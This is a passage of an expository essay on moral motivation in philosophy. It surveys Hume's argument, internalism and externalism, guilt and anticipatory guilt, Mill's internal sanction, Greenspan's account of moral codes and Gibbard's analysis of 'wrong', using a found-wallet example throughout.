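# How moral 'ought' judgements move people: guilt, empathy and anticipatory emotion

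## What it means for an 'ought' to move someone

Moral motivation is people's tendency to act on their own judgements about right and wrong. Most people feel some pull towards what they judge they ought to do, and some discomfort at the thought of not doing it. The subject belongs partly to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what moral words mean, and partly to moral psychology, the study of how people come to make such judgements and act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether the pull is part of the judgement or comes from something else, such as a desire or an emotion.

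One small example contains most of what needs explaining. A woman finds a wallet on a café bench with eighty pounds and a driving licence inside, and nobody is watching. She judges that keeping it would be wrong, feels uneasy at the thought of keeping it, and hands it in at the counter.

### The judgement, the reason and the push

The finder's judgement is that keeping the wallet would be wrong. Her reason is whatever counts against keeping it, presumably that the money belongs to somebody who will miss it. The push is whatever in her gets her to act. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan reserves the term "motivational force" for this push, which she takes to be causal or close to it, and uses "normativity" for the power of a consideration to justify an act.

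A person can have a good reason to do something without feeling any push to do it. If the finder had been exhausted or indifferent, she might have felt nothing, though the owner's claim to the money would have been just as good. A person can also feel pushed towards something they have no good reason to do. In *Cousins of Regret*, Adam Morton discusses the episode in Mark Twain's novel in which Huckleberry Finn has helped the slave Jim to escape. Huck believes, as his upbringing taught him, that he has wronged Jim's owner, and his conscience troubles him for not having told anybody, though he had no good reason to tell.

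The motivation also tends to change when the judgement changes. If a note in the wallet invited whoever found it to keep the cash, the finder would probably change her mind about what was wrong and stop feeling drawn to the counter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) treats this pattern as the basic phenomenon. The pattern doesn't require the motivation to be strong, and other desires may override it. The philosopher David Copp has doubted that the pattern is as regular as most people suppose.

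The unease is harder to classify. It might be the motivation itself, part of what she means by "wrong", or just a feeling that occurs at the same time.

### Hume's argument

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the best-known argument about where the push comes from. It appears in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, and it runs roughly like this:

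1. Morals influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people feel or do.
3. So morals do not derive from reason alone.

Hume based his claim that moral judgements influence conduct on common experience. He observed that people are often "deter'd from some actions by the opinion of injustice", and argued that teaching moral rules would have little point if they had no effect on what people do. The influence need not be decisive, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* points out, someone can recognise a duty and still fail to do it.

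Hume gave two arguments for the claim about reason. In the first, he divided reasoning into two kinds, working out relations between ideas (as in arithmetic) and working out matters of fact, chiefly what causes what. Suppose the finder counts the notes, reads the address on the licence and infers that the owner will have trouble getting home. On Hume's view, she still has no impulse to do anything until she cares about something, such as the owner's trouble or her own comfort. Her reasoning then steers that impulse but does not create it. His second argument was that reason discovers truth and falsehood, but a passion represents nothing and so cannot be true or false. Reason therefore cannot produce or prevent a passion by finding it correct or mistaken.

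The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* identifies gaps in this argument. The conclusion follows only if moral judgements move people by themselves, without the help of a further passion, and Hume offers no support for that. If the finder's judgement moves her only because she also wants to be decent, then reason might have produced the judgement. Hume also held that "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive", meaning that if reason alone cannot produce action, and moral judgement does, then reason alone cannot produce moral judgement. That principle is doubtful, and he does not defend it. His conclusion is also narrower than many readers have taken it to be. He thought that some beliefs come from the senses and some from sympathy, so a judgement that does not come from reason alone could still be a belief.

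Present-day philosophers mostly argue about a stricter version, in a formulation due to Russ Shafer-Landau:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate people nor produce any state that does.
3. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

It is unclear whether Hume himself would have accepted this, as Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*. But it is useful for classifying most later views by which of its claims they reject.

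*Internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily brings some motivation to act accordingly. *Externalists* deny this and hold that the motivation comes from something added to the judgement, such as a desire or an emotion. Externalists such as Peter Railton and David Brink can therefore say that the finder has an ordinary belief about the wallet and that her motivation comes from elsewhere, perhaps from sympathy with the owner or a wish to be able to justify herself. Brink stresses that the link between judgement and motivation can be widespread and predictable without being necessary.

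John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon reject the premise about beliefs instead. They think the finder's grasp of her situation can be enough to move her, without any prior desire. Humeans answer that beliefs aim to fit the world while desires aim to change it, so no single state could easily do both. Shafer-Landau rejects both premises. He holds that a moral belief can move the finder unaided, but may fail to do so when she is severely depressed or exhausted. Non-cognitivists accept the whole argument and hold that her thinking it wrong to keep the wallet consists in an attitude against keeping it, which is closer to a desire than to a belief.

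Michael Smith accepts refined versions of both premises and still thinks moral judgements are beliefs. On his account, the finder's judgement is a belief about what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Anyone who is rational and holds such a belief will want to act accordingly.

### The amoralist

Externalists usually argue from the *amoralist*, a rational person who makes moral judgements and is indifferent to them. An example is a second finder who sincerely agrees that keeping the wallet is wrong and pockets it without any reluctance. Greenspan insists that the amoralist must be fully capable of acting morally, so weakness of will and depression do not count. She also thinks that amoralism limited to one area of life is quite common. For example, someone can accept that eating factory-farmed animals is wrong and make no effort to stop.

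Internalists have traditionally replied that the second finder either does not understand what "wrong" means or is not sincere. She may be using the word in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong. An unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence talks this way to a judge. Externalists find the reply ad hoc. They say they can easily imagine an amoralist, so the idea contains no contradiction.

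Such cases have led many internalists to weaken their claim. Some now say that judgement brings motivation only in people who are psychologically normal, practically rational or morally perceptive. One objection is that this claim becomes empty if "rational" just means "motivated by one's judgements". Others say that a moral judgement can occur without motivation if it is connected in the right way to judgements that do motivate. Someone who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years may feel that she has done enough and lose all drive to continue, while still judging that she ought to. On this view, it is enough that her earlier judgements moved her. It may even be enough that such judgements move other people in her community. Greenspan's *general internalism* is a similar view, on which motivating people is essential to moral language as a whole but not to each moral judgement.

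Philosophers disagree about moral motivation. Of the 1,429 respondents to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, a 2020 survey question, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39% accepted or leaned towards externalism.

Researchers have also tested the intuitions of people who aren't committed to a theory. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) described a woman called Anna, who has to choose between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 goes to starving children. Anna classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but she has no impulse to take it and feels no guilt. When asked whether Anna *understands* that not taking it is wrong, 76% of participants said yes, but in a separate group asked whether she *believes* it, only 46% did.

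Even the 46% may overstate support for externalism. When the researchers rewrote the story so that Anna merely tracks how most people use the word "wrong", 45% still credited her with the belief, though only 20% agreed that she "herself thinks" it. So a fair number of people seem willing to say that someone "believes" an act is wrong when she has no moral opinion of her own. Results in this area are also unstable. Shaun Nichols found that 85% of 26 students thought an unmoved criminal really understood that hurting people is wrong, but when Björnsson and colleagues put the same story, word for word, to 93 people, the figure was 48%. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund (2013) concluded that lay intuitions give little support to the best-known forms of internalism, but their stories didn't rule out that the characters had some motivation. Intuitions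 about invented people seem unlikely to settle the matter, which is one reason to look at real people and their feelings.

### Guilt and the feelings near it

*Guilt* is a painful feeling about something one has done or failed to do and thinks one is answerable for. If the finder had kept the wallet, she might have felt guilt that evening, unable to stop thinking about having taken it. Morton analyses such feelings by the point of view the person imagines, which in guilt is that of someone with authority condemning her for that particular act.

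*Shame* is a painful feeling about what one is or how one appears. If the finder kept the wallet and then realised that a waiter had seen her, she might feel that she looked like a thief and never go back to that café. According to *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023), shame makes people want to withdraw, whereas guilt makes them want to repair what they did, which here would mean posting the wallet back.

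*Regret* is the wish that one had chosen otherwise, and it need not be moral. The finder might regret handing in the wallet if she misses her bus while the manager fills out a form. Morton doubts that the distinctions between these emotions are very deep, and Spanish uses one word for both shame and embarrassment. The distinctions still matter here because an experiment that makes people want to hide has not produced the feeling that makes them want to put things right.

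All of these look back on something already done. The finder in the original case has done nothing yet, so her unease cannot be ordinary guilt. It is *anticipatory guilt*, discomfort felt now at the thought of doing something she takes to be wrong. *Anticipated guilt* is a prediction, such as "If I keep this, I'll feel terrible tomorrow", which she can make quite calmly. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters for evidence. Answers to a questionnaire item such as "How guilty would you feel?" record predictions, and cannot show whether people feel pain at the moment of choice. Greenspan has that immediate pain in mind when she describes anticipatory guilt as a goad towards action.

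Some of the finder's unease may have more to do with the owner than with herself. *Empathy* is feeling something like what another person feels because that person feels it. Hume called it "sympathy" and described how it works. We see the signs of a feeling in someone, or just its usual cause, and form an idea of the feeling, which becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself. Seeing instruments laid out for a stranger's surgery can be enough. So the finder can empathise with the owner even though he isn't there. She looks at the photograph on the licence, pictures him patting his empty pockets, and feels a little of his panic.

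*Emotional contagion* is cruder: someone catches a mood without attending to whose it is or why. If the owner burst back into the café in a panic, people at the next table might grow tense before they knew he had lost anything. *Concern* is wanting things to go well for someone. The finder could want the owner to get his money back without sharing his panic. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what someone feels. A pickpocket may understand the owner's panic very well without sharing it or caring about it.

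### Handing it in for other reasons

A third finder looks up, notices a camera above the till, and takes the wallet to the counter. She has complied with the norm, but her judgement that keeping the wallet is wrong played no part, and she would have kept the eighty pounds if the camera had been broken. Andrew Sneddon, one of the philosophers whose arguments Björklund and colleagues review, holds that people like her can make genuine moral judgements and need not be irrational. An observer could not tell her from the first finder, so a study that counts returned wallets measures compliance, and further evidence is needed to draw conclusions about the force of an "ought".

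Guilt complicates this distinction. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* describes guilt as a punishment that people who break moral norms inflict on themselves, and holds that anticipating it makes people conform even when nobody would retaliate. John Stuart Mill called such pains of conscience the "internal sanctions" of morality. One might then suspect that a finder who returns the wallet to avoid feeling guilty is only avoiding punishment, like someone who returns it because a camera is watching.

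The suspicion is partly fair. Smith argues that a good person cares directly about things like other people's welfare, and that someone who cared only about doing the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, would be making a fetish of morality. A finder who cared only about her own peace of mind would seem even further from caring about the owner. The externalist Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies to Smith that a general wish to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for others, and can even give rise to it. The same may be true of a dislike of feeling guilty. Guilt also differs from the camera, which deters the third finder whatever she thinks about keeping wallets. Her guilt usually depends on her thinking it wrong, so it would tend to fade if she changed her mind, though (as with Huck) it sometimes lingers. A motive that depends on the judgement in this way may be the judgement's own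 force.

The finder might have judged just as sincerely, and walked to the counter just as promptly, without any unease. If unease did help move her, she was not born with it, which raises the questions of how she came to feel it and what happens to people who never do. She might also tell herself "I mustn't keep this", which sounds stronger than "I ought to hand this in". It is not obvious whether the stronger word reflects a stronger feeling or only a stricter rule.

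## The view that painful feeling gives 'ought' its force

One explanation is that the finder takes the wallet to the counter because the thought of keeping it hurts, and that people are describing this hurt when they say duty binds them. Mill gave roughly this explanation in *Utilitarianism* in 1863, and Greenspan has since built a more elaborate theory on a similar idea. They disagree about whether the feeling has any bearing on which acts are wrong.

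### Mill's internal sanction

People who feel bound not to rob or murder may not feel bound to promote the general happiness, as Mill's moral theory requires, and may ask why they should. Mill replied that the same question arises for any moral standard, and he called people's motives for obeying a standard its "sanctions". The external sanctions are mainly the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure, from other people or from God. The internal sanction is the mental pain that comes with breaching a duty. In serious cases, a person with a well-trained conscience shrinks from the act as if it were impossible.

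Mill thought that the binding force of duty consists entirely in "a mass of feeling which must be broken through" before people can violate their own standard of right. If they violate it anyway, he thought, the feeling will probably return as remorse. He suggested that people suspect something more mysterious because the feeling is so mixed up with sympathy, love, fear, religion, childhood memories and the wish for other people's esteem.

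The internal sanction therefore does not restrain people who lack the feeling, and Mill accepted that only external sanctions will. Duty motivates everybody else exactly as strongly as they feel it. Believing that duty is an objective fact adds no motivation by itself, just as belief in God, apart from expected rewards and punishments, affects conduct only through religious feeling. A critic might worry that people who think conscience is only a feeling will try to get rid of it when it becomes inconvenient. Mill replied that people already silence their consciences easily, whatever their philosophy. That seems true, but it shows only that other theories have the same problem.

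Mill believed that moral feelings are natural even though people acquire them, much as they acquire speech and farming. He also thought that early training could attach these feelings to almost anything, however absurd or harmful, so the internal sanction enforces morality without determining its content. The same sort of pain can enforce a duty to keep promises and Huckleberry Finn's supposed duty to report a runaway slave, so feeling it doesn't show that the duty is real. Mill relied on the principle of utility to show which duties are real, and he argued for that principle separately.

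Mill did think that human nature makes some moral codes more durable than others. Wholly artificial associations tend to dissolve once educated people analyse them, but he expected the feeling attached to utility to survive because it fits people's existing desire to be in unity with their fellow creatures. This is a claim about which duties people will go on feeling, however, and a duty could be real even if people found it hard to feel.

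### How children learn "wrong"

Greenspan (1998), in *Moral Responses and Moral Theory*, agrees that painful feelings supply much of the motivation behind moral judgements. But she objects to treating them as motivation that philosophers can add after working out what morality requires. Her argument starts with how children learn.

A small child gets sad and angry before she has any moral ideas, and she picks up feelings from the people around her. Even infants cry when they hear another infant crying. Parents build on these tendencies. When a child does something they have forbidden, they make a show of anger and say "Bad girl!" If she has hurt her brother, they also stress how upset he is. Greenspan argues that the child learns a rule against hitting her brother, an early form of guilt, and the use of words like "bad" and "wrong" more or less together, through episodes like this. On this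 account, parents do not first teach moral words and then use them to explain the rules, nor do they just attach a fully formed sense of guilt to the right acts.

The earliest lessons cannot rely on moral language, because the child has none. A parent says "Don't!" and looks angry before the child acts, which would help to explain why the child comes to feel uncomfortable at the mere thought of the act. In time "Don't!" becomes "Mustn't do that". Greenspan suggests that morality may have begun in similar small steps, with commands from someone powerful coming before any judgements about right and wrong.

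Greenspan (2002) allows that some moral feeling may be innate, and she doesn't claim that all of it comes from punishment. Parents in different societies may rely on different feelings, and she suggests that different mixtures of love, anger, empathy and the urge to retaliate could produce different moral codes. Her argument requires only that teaching can shape these feelings and tie them to moral words.

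### Goads and goals

Many philosophers who follow Hume would say that a desire moves the finder. Greenspan thinks the word "desire" has become too broad to explain much. Philosophers now use it for any want or preference, and a preference is hard to distinguish from the tendency to act that it is supposed to explain. Saying that the finder wanted to return the wallet therefore says little more than that she was disposed to return it. Earlier British philosophers used "desire" in a way that suggested unease, and Greenspan wants to restore that element.

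This leads her to distinguish goals from goads. A goal is something a person aims at and can put off, as the finder might put off being honest or learning Italian. A goad is a discomfort that she already feels and wants to escape. On Greenspan's account, emotions direct attention by making a thought comfortable or uncomfortable to have, and discomfort holds attention particularly well. If the finder only preferred not to be a thief, she could weigh that preference against eighty pounds and stop thinking about the wallet. Because she is uneasy, she keeps thinking about it until she acts.

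Some psychologists think instead that emotion influences behaviour mainly as feedback. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* cites a review which reached this conclusion. People feel bad about something they did, think it over, and behave differently next time. Someone who flirted with a stranger and then felt guilty towards their partner might avoid flirting at the next party. On this view, the finder may be acting on an expectation she formed from earlier guilt, and the unease she feels in the café may contribute very little. The two views are partly compatible, because past guilt must somehow influence her when she chooses, and a twinge of discomfort is one way that could happen. But a calm prediction is another, and Greenspan's view requires the discomfort to supply at least some of the motivation.

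### Essential in general, absent in particular

If people learn moral language as Greenspan describes, that would explain why they usually feel some discomfort when they recognise an obligation they haven't met. But the connection is only rough, because adults can undo some of the associations they formed in childhood, and some people never formed them in certain areas of life.

Some people think factory farming is wrong and go on eating the meat. A strict internalist has to deny that such a person really thinks it wrong, and a standard externalist sees nothing puzzling in the case. Greenspan accepts that the judgement is sincere but still finds the case puzzling, because it is hard to say what it would mean to accept a prohibition on one's own future conduct while feeling no barrier to breaking it. Her solution is that the person is judging by an ideal standard that they regard as impracticable.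 That makes sense as an exception, whether or not it would make sense to treat the whole of morality this way.

This is the basis of Greenspan's general internalism. Part of the purpose of moral language is to get people to do things, and it can serve that purpose even if a particular judgement doesn't motivate a particular person. She acknowledges that her view is a version of externalism on the usual definitions, and the paper's subtitle calls it "Socially-based Externalist Ethics". But she rejects ordinary externalism's idea that moral language and motivation are connected only by accident.

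### A two-level account of "wrong"

Greenspan sets out her account of the word "wrong" by comparing it with *response-dependence*, the idea that some concepts depend on how people would respond in suitable conditions. Colour is the standard example. On this view, something is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. Philosophers have often treated "wrong" in the same way, with an impartial and well-informed "ideal observer" in place of the normal one. The two accounts of "wrong" go roughly like this:

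- *Ideal observer:* an act is wrong if it would seem wrong to anyone who judged it in ideal conditions.
- *Greenspan:* an act is wrong if any viable moral code would forbid it.

A moral code, in her sense, is a system of norms, written or unwritten, that a society enforces or could enforce. It is "viable" if it adequately promotes what she calls group flourishing. A viable code need not be the best possible one, and several codes could be viable.

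The account has two levels because it explains wrongness by what a society would forbid, and then explains forbidding by how individuals react. Someone who says that stealing is wrong is making a claim about the norms of a well-ordered society, not reporting her own disapproval or anyone else's. But a norm against stealing exists only if enough people blame thieves, shun them or support punishing them. No particular person has to react this way, so an amoralist can recognise that any viable code would forbid an act and still not care.

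The word "any" keeps the account from making wrongness relative to each society. Suppose one society forbids adult children to defy their parents, and this rule is a sensible part of how people there organise their lives. If another viable code could do without the rule, defying one's parents is forbidden in that society but not wrong in Greenspan's sense. Conversely, a practice could be wrong even though every existing society permits it.

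Much depends on what counts as flourishing. A group that practised slavery might flourish by some crude measures, and Greenspan concedes that to exclude such cases she may have to build a requirement of justice into the idea of flourishing or rely on moral intuition. That would be a serious problem if she were trying to reduce wrongness to something non-moral, but she says she isn't. She wants to locate wrongness in social practices and their purposes, so that people can argue about it without arguing about mysterious properties of acts.

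The account also fits how people defend their moral judgements. When someone asks the finder why it would be wrong to keep the wallet, she talks about the owner, and it would be odd for her to cite her own feelings or those of an ideal observer. Greenspan can agree, since she justifies prohibitions by what life in a group requires. Feelings still count as evidence. If parents have taught children roughly the right things, "It just feels wrong" is a fair reason to hold back from an act, though it doesn't prove the act is wrong.

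### What people can be taught

Unlike Mill, Greenspan thinks that human feeling affects the content of morality as well as its enforcement. She thinks this because a moral code is viable only if children can learn it through the feelings they naturally have and adults can live with it.

Moral rules must therefore be fairly simple, because a code that drew very fine distinctions between degrees of wrongdoing would be hard to teach widely. Greenspan suggests that this may be why people have mixed feelings about very minor shoplifting or tax evasion, which a simple rule condemns but which hardly seems to matter.

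Greenspan's view also has a consequence for whom morality protects. Infants cry when they hear other infants cry, and they are not very selective about it. Societies shape this tendency differently, but Greenspan thinks a moral code that cut off concern at some artificial line would be hard to sustain in the long run. She leaves open whether the line may exclude other species. This part of her argument seems rather optimistic, since societies have kept up narrow circles of concern for centuries. Greenspan admits that this is possible, "particularly in isolated states of society".

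The philosopher André Galois objected that people might turn out to have a psychological need for a ban on stepping on cracks in the pavement. Every viable moral code would then forbid it, and Greenspan's account seems to imply that stepping on a crack would be morally wrong. Greenspan answers that a fuller version of her account would need criteria for which rules belong in a moral code. People also have a natural need to find coherent reasons for their rules, which can help to separate moral prohibitions from others that draw on the same emotions. This answer is reasonable, but it means that feeling only rules out some codes, and that much of what remains has to be settled by reasoning.

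### Guilt as anger turned on oneself

Greenspan (1995) discusses guilt at length in *Practical Guilt* and thinks of it as a product of empathy. When the child hits her brother, he gets angry. She picks up his anger, as she picks up other feelings, and finds that it is directed at her. She feels guilty when she takes on that anger, or something like it, as her own. Parents who show their anger and draw attention to the brother's tears are therefore giving her what she needs to feel guilty.

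Norrie (2018), in *Animals Who Think and Love*, finds two conflicting explanations of guilt in Freud, one in which people turn other people's anger inwards and one in which they identify lovingly with others. Greenspan's account combines elements of both, because in it the guilty person comes to share the victim's anger.

In a thesis on how people should feel about their own pasts, Mason tests this account on invented cases. In one, Victor smashes up a bus stop, knowing vandalism is wrong, and gets caught. He wishes he hadn't done it, and decides to vandalise only street signs on quiet country lanes in future. He feels bad and thinks he acted wrongly, but he plainly doesn't feel guilty. Greenspan can explain why, since other people's anger bothers Victor only because it led to his punishment.

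Lloyd is a harder case. He steals a library book that hardly anyone else borrows. He soon becomes angry with himself and can't enjoy reading it, so he decides to put it back on the shelf. He never thinks about the librarian or other readers, or that anyone could rightly be angry with him. He thinks only that he stole the book and that stealing is wrong. Mason considers whether Lloyd might have learned guilt through empathy as a child and now feels it without empathizing first. This is possible, but Mason sees no reason to think it must be true, since this might be the first time Lloyd has felt guilty.

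Lloyd's case does seem to show that empathy with a victim's anger is not part of the definition of guilt. But it does limited damage to Greenspan's wider theory, which needs guilt to be a discomfort that parents can teach and that depends on the thought of having done wrong. Lloyd's guilt could meet both conditions. An invented case can't settle whether any real person comes to feel guilt without first having empathised with somebody they hurt.

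### When every option is wrong

Greenspan also uses guilt to explain moral dilemmas in which someone cannot avoid doing wrong, through no fault of her own. Suppose a woman has promised a dying friend never to tell his daughter that he was not her biological father. Years later the daughter asks her directly, and refusing to answer would give the secret away. The woman must either lie or break her promise.

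Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist, arguing that once the woman has weighed everything up, one of the two options must be permissible. Greenspan thinks such dilemmas are a predictable result of having rules simple enough to teach. "Don't lie" and "Keep your promises" are good rules for children to learn, but they will occasionally conflict. A code with an exception for every conflict would be too complicated for anyone to learn.

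Both prohibitions are supposed to motivate the woman to comply, but she can comply with only one, which is a difficulty for a theory of motivation. Greenspan answers that emotion can take the place of action. If the woman lies, she can still feel guilty about breaking the rule against lying, and this self-punishment shows that the rule still has force for her. Greenspan thinks guilt also protects virtue against luck in this way. Bad luck can leave a good person without any acceptable option, but she can still respond as a good person would, by feeling guilty.

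It may seem unfair that the woman should suffer for something she couldn't avoid. *How Should One Feel?* (2002) argues that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt, remorse or regret about a dilemma. The paper challenges the idea that these feelings are understandable by-products of a healthy moral education, a view close to Greenspan's own.

Greenspan's defence relies on a distinction between feeling guilty and believing that one is guilty. The central example in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility* (Greenspan 1992) is a driver who kills a child in an accident that nobody could have prevented. The driver may feel guilty without believing that he did anything wrong. Greenspan holds that the *thought* of having done wrong is enough for the feeling of guilt, and that dwelling on that thought can be appropriate when part of the evidence supports it, even if the evidence as a whole does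 not.

Meriste (2025), in *The Emotion of Guilt*, takes drivers who have accidentally killed someone as evidence against the traditional definition of guilt as a painful feeling about having done something morally wrong. She quotes people who grow impatient when friends tell them that it was only an accident. Meriste lists Greenspan among the supporters of the traditional definition, and argues that they must either deny that these drivers feel guilt or accuse them of judging themselves irrationally. Greenspan seems to avoid this choice, because she does not require the driver to judge himself at all. It is less clear that this helps with the drivers Meriste has in mind, some of whom may be troubled simply by having taken a life, without even entertaining the thought that they did wrong.

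### Guilt about something not yet done

A painful feeling can push someone to do what they ought only if it comes before the act, when the person has nothing yet to feel guilty about. This raises the question of what anticipatory guilt is.

The painful feeling might be ordinary guilt about the future. Meriste (2019) argues in *Can You Feel Guilt about the Future?* that guilt isn't always about the past and can also be about the present or the future. This is easier to believe if the finder has already decided to keep the wallet, because she then has a decision to feel guilty about. It is harder to believe if she is only considering keeping it.

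The pain might instead be imagined guilt. Mason describes anticipatory guilt as what people feel when they imagine or anticipate having done the act. The finder pictures herself at home with the money and the owner's anger, and feels some of the guilt that would follow. Her pain is real even though she has only imagined the act, much as a frightening film can cause real fear. This explanation suits Greenspan's theory well because she thinks guilt requires only a thought, not a belief.

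A third possibility is that the finder is anxious *about* guilt. *Guilt, moral anxiety, and moral staining* discusses a related condition, in which people worry obsessively about whether some minor thing they did was wrong. It explains their worry as anxiety about guilt, which they think of as a stain that wrongdoing leaves on a person. The finder could have the same anxiety about a stain she has not yet acquired. The philosopher David Velleman would distinguish guilt from anxiety less sharply. According to Mason, he thinks guilt is itself partly an anxiety, which people feel when they have no claim to be spared other people's resentment or mistrust.

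Greenspan does not insist on one answer, and speaks of "anticipatory guilt or some similar psychological goad". Any discomfort will serve her purpose if it depends on the thought that the act is wrong. But the answer affects what the finder is trying to avoid. Suppose the finder knew she would forget the whole episode by morning. That should calm her if she is anxious about feeling guilty tomorrow, but it should make little difference if she is disturbed by the picture of herself as someone who kept the wallet. Most people probably feel a mixture of the two.

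### Is it only an escape from discomfort?

If the pain of guilt is what moves people to act, someone who acts from guilt may only be looking after herself. Herdt, in *The Role of Guilt in the Development of Virtue*, discusses a version of this complaint by the philosopher Christian Miller. Miller reviewed psychological studies of guilt and helping, and concluded that guilt makes people more helpful. But on the leading explanation, they help to get rid of the guilt, which is not how a compassionate person would be motivated.

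Part of the reply is that a feeling can move someone to act without being what she cares about. A father hears his daughter coughing in the night, and worry gets him out of bed. Earplugs would spare him the noise and perhaps some of the worry, but he would not see them as a solution, because he is worried about her. Guilt can work the same way. If the finder is uneasy about what would happen to the owner, a pill that removed her unease would not give her what she wants.

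Herdt adds that guilt can lead to concern for the other person, because people who feel guilty tend to think about what they did and whom they hurt, and may then take that person's point of view and empathise. As evidence that empathy can produce unselfish motives, she cites thirty-one experiments that the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran over about two decades. They reasoned that people who help only to relieve their own distress will leave if leaving is easy. People who felt little empathy did tend to leave, while people who felt a lot of it tended to stay and help. The researchers found the same difference when nobody would know whether a participant had helped. Participants with high empathy also felt bad when their attempt to help failed through no fault of their own, which should not have bothered someone who only wanted to avoid guilt.

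These experiments are good evidence that empathy can make people care about others for their own sake, but weaker evidence about guilt. Herdt's link between the two rests largely on studies in which people prone to guilt were also more empathetic, and this correlation does not show that guilt produces the empathy. So some people who act from guilt may well be acting for relief, as Miller says. Greenspan could accept this without giving up her theory, which is about what gives moral judgements their force, not whether someone deserves credit for responding to it.

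The complaint is stronger when the discomfort is anxiety about one's own future guilt, because then the person really is acting to get relief. It also counts more against Mill than against Greenspan. If the force of duty is only the strength of a feeling, it is hard to see what a person would lose by finding a painless way to stop having it. Greenspan can say that the act would still be wrong, since any viable moral code would forbid it.

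### Can something essential be missing?

An externalist may object that if a person can sincerely judge that factory farming is wrong and feel nothing, then the feeling is not part of the judgement. On this objection, Greenspan seems to give up the internalist's claim while still using the internalist's word by calling feeling "essential" to moral language in general.

But something can be essential to a practice without being present in every instance of it. A banknote that is lost before anyone spends it is still money, though it would not be if nobody had ever accepted notes as payment. For Greenspan, morality similarly needs emotion to move people only "most of the time", so emotion can fail to move someone in a particular case.

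 An unmoved speaker can call an act wrong, and other people will understand her, because most people who talk that way are moved.

The reply works, but it shows only that a morality needs some reliable source of motivation. This is a weaker conclusion than Greenspan's emphasis on guilt might suggest, because it leaves open whether the source has to be painful. Affection, pride or the wish for praise might provide some of the motivation, and Greenspan herself says only that a viable code must be able to rely on emotion or "some such source". Her case for discomfort in particular rests on the psychological claim that discomfort is especially good at holding attention, which could turn out to be only partly true.

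### Does teaching settle meaning?

The remaining objection is that the way people learn a word need not be part of what the word means. A child may learn "seven" by counting sweets, and may go on feeling a little hungry whenever she hears it, but sweets are not part of what "seven" means. Similarly, parents may teach "wrong" by showing anger, and anger may not be part of what "wrong" means.

Greenspan would agree that the history of a word does not fix its meaning. She says her account is "not intended as a semantical analysis", and she does not think that a person who calls an act wrong is expressing or describing guilt. She connects the judgement to guilt through the idea of a viable code. To call an act wrong is to say that any viable code would forbid it, and a code is viable only if people can learn it and be moved by it. Sweets used to teach counting have no comparable role in arithmetic,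 since seven would still be prime if nobody could be taught to count.

That answers the objection for anyone who accepts the two-level account of "wrong", but other philosophers need not accept it. Someone who thinks that "wrong" just means "causes needless suffering" can agree with everything Greenspan says about childhood and treat it as an explanation of why people happen to care about wrongness. What she says about teaching is therefore compatible with ordinary externalism, and she has to rely on her account of moral codes to rule externalism out. Philosophers who want a closer tie between guilt and meaning have to make the feeling part of the judgement's content.

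## The view that guilt is part of what 'wrong' means

Some philosophers think that nobody can explain what "wrong" means without mentioning guilt. This claim is stronger than Greenspan's, which connects wrongness with guilt only through the moral codes people can learn and live by. It also goes beyond Mill's claim that the pain of conscience gives duty its force, though the idea behind it also comes from Mill.

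### Mill on punishment

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that people don't call an act wrong unless they mean to imply that the person ought to be punished for it. The punishment may come from the law, from other people's opinion or, failing those, from "the reproaches of his own conscience". He describes a duty as something others may exact from a person "as one exacts a debt". They may have good reasons not to exact it, but the person would have no right to complain if they did.

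Mill used this idea to separate what is wrong from what is less than ideal. When the finder handed in the wallet, she could have added twenty pounds of her own to cheer the owner up. People might have admired her for it, but nobody thinks she deserves reproach for not doing it. According to *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism*, Mill drew the distinction to accommodate common-sense ideas about imperfection and partiality. Without it, a utilitarian might have to say that people act wrongly whenever they could have produced more happiness.

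Mill's remark is about what wrongdoers *ought* to suffer. A thief without a conscience feels no reproach, but people can still think that he should. Later philosophers can therefore connect "wrong" with guilt without claiming that everyone who does wrong feels guilty.

### Gibbard's analysis

The philosopher Allan Gibbard turned Mill's remark into a definition in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Darwall (2022), in *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts*, quotes his first version, on which an act is morally wrong if and only if:

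- it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty for doing it, and
- it is rational for others to resent that person for doing it.

"Rational" here means that the feeling makes sense, not that it is useful. If guilt would drive somebody to a breakdown, they have a reason to avoid feeling it, but they may still have something to feel guilty about. Gibbard sometimes writes "angry" instead of "resent", and Darwall adds "blame", because only victims and those who identify with them can properly resent an act.

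On this analysis, when the finder thinks keeping the wallet would be wrong, she thinks it would make sense for her to feel guilty if she kept it, and for the owner and anyone else who heard about it to feel angry. If a note inside had invited the finder to keep the cash, neither feeling would make sense, and keeping the cash would not be wrong.

This view needs revising to allow for excuses. Suppose a man overwhelmed by grief lashes out at a friend offering condolences. What he does is wrong, but it would be harsh to blame him. Gibbard therefore defines standards of wrongness as those a person is *prima facie* blameworthy for not using to rule out an act, which leaves room for an excuse. Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, instead defines an act as wrong if it is fitting for someone to feel obligated beforehand not to do it. He describes this feeling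 as a "guilt-tinged aversion", which is close to anticipatory guilt. The grieving man should have felt it before lashing out, even if he needn't feel guilty now.

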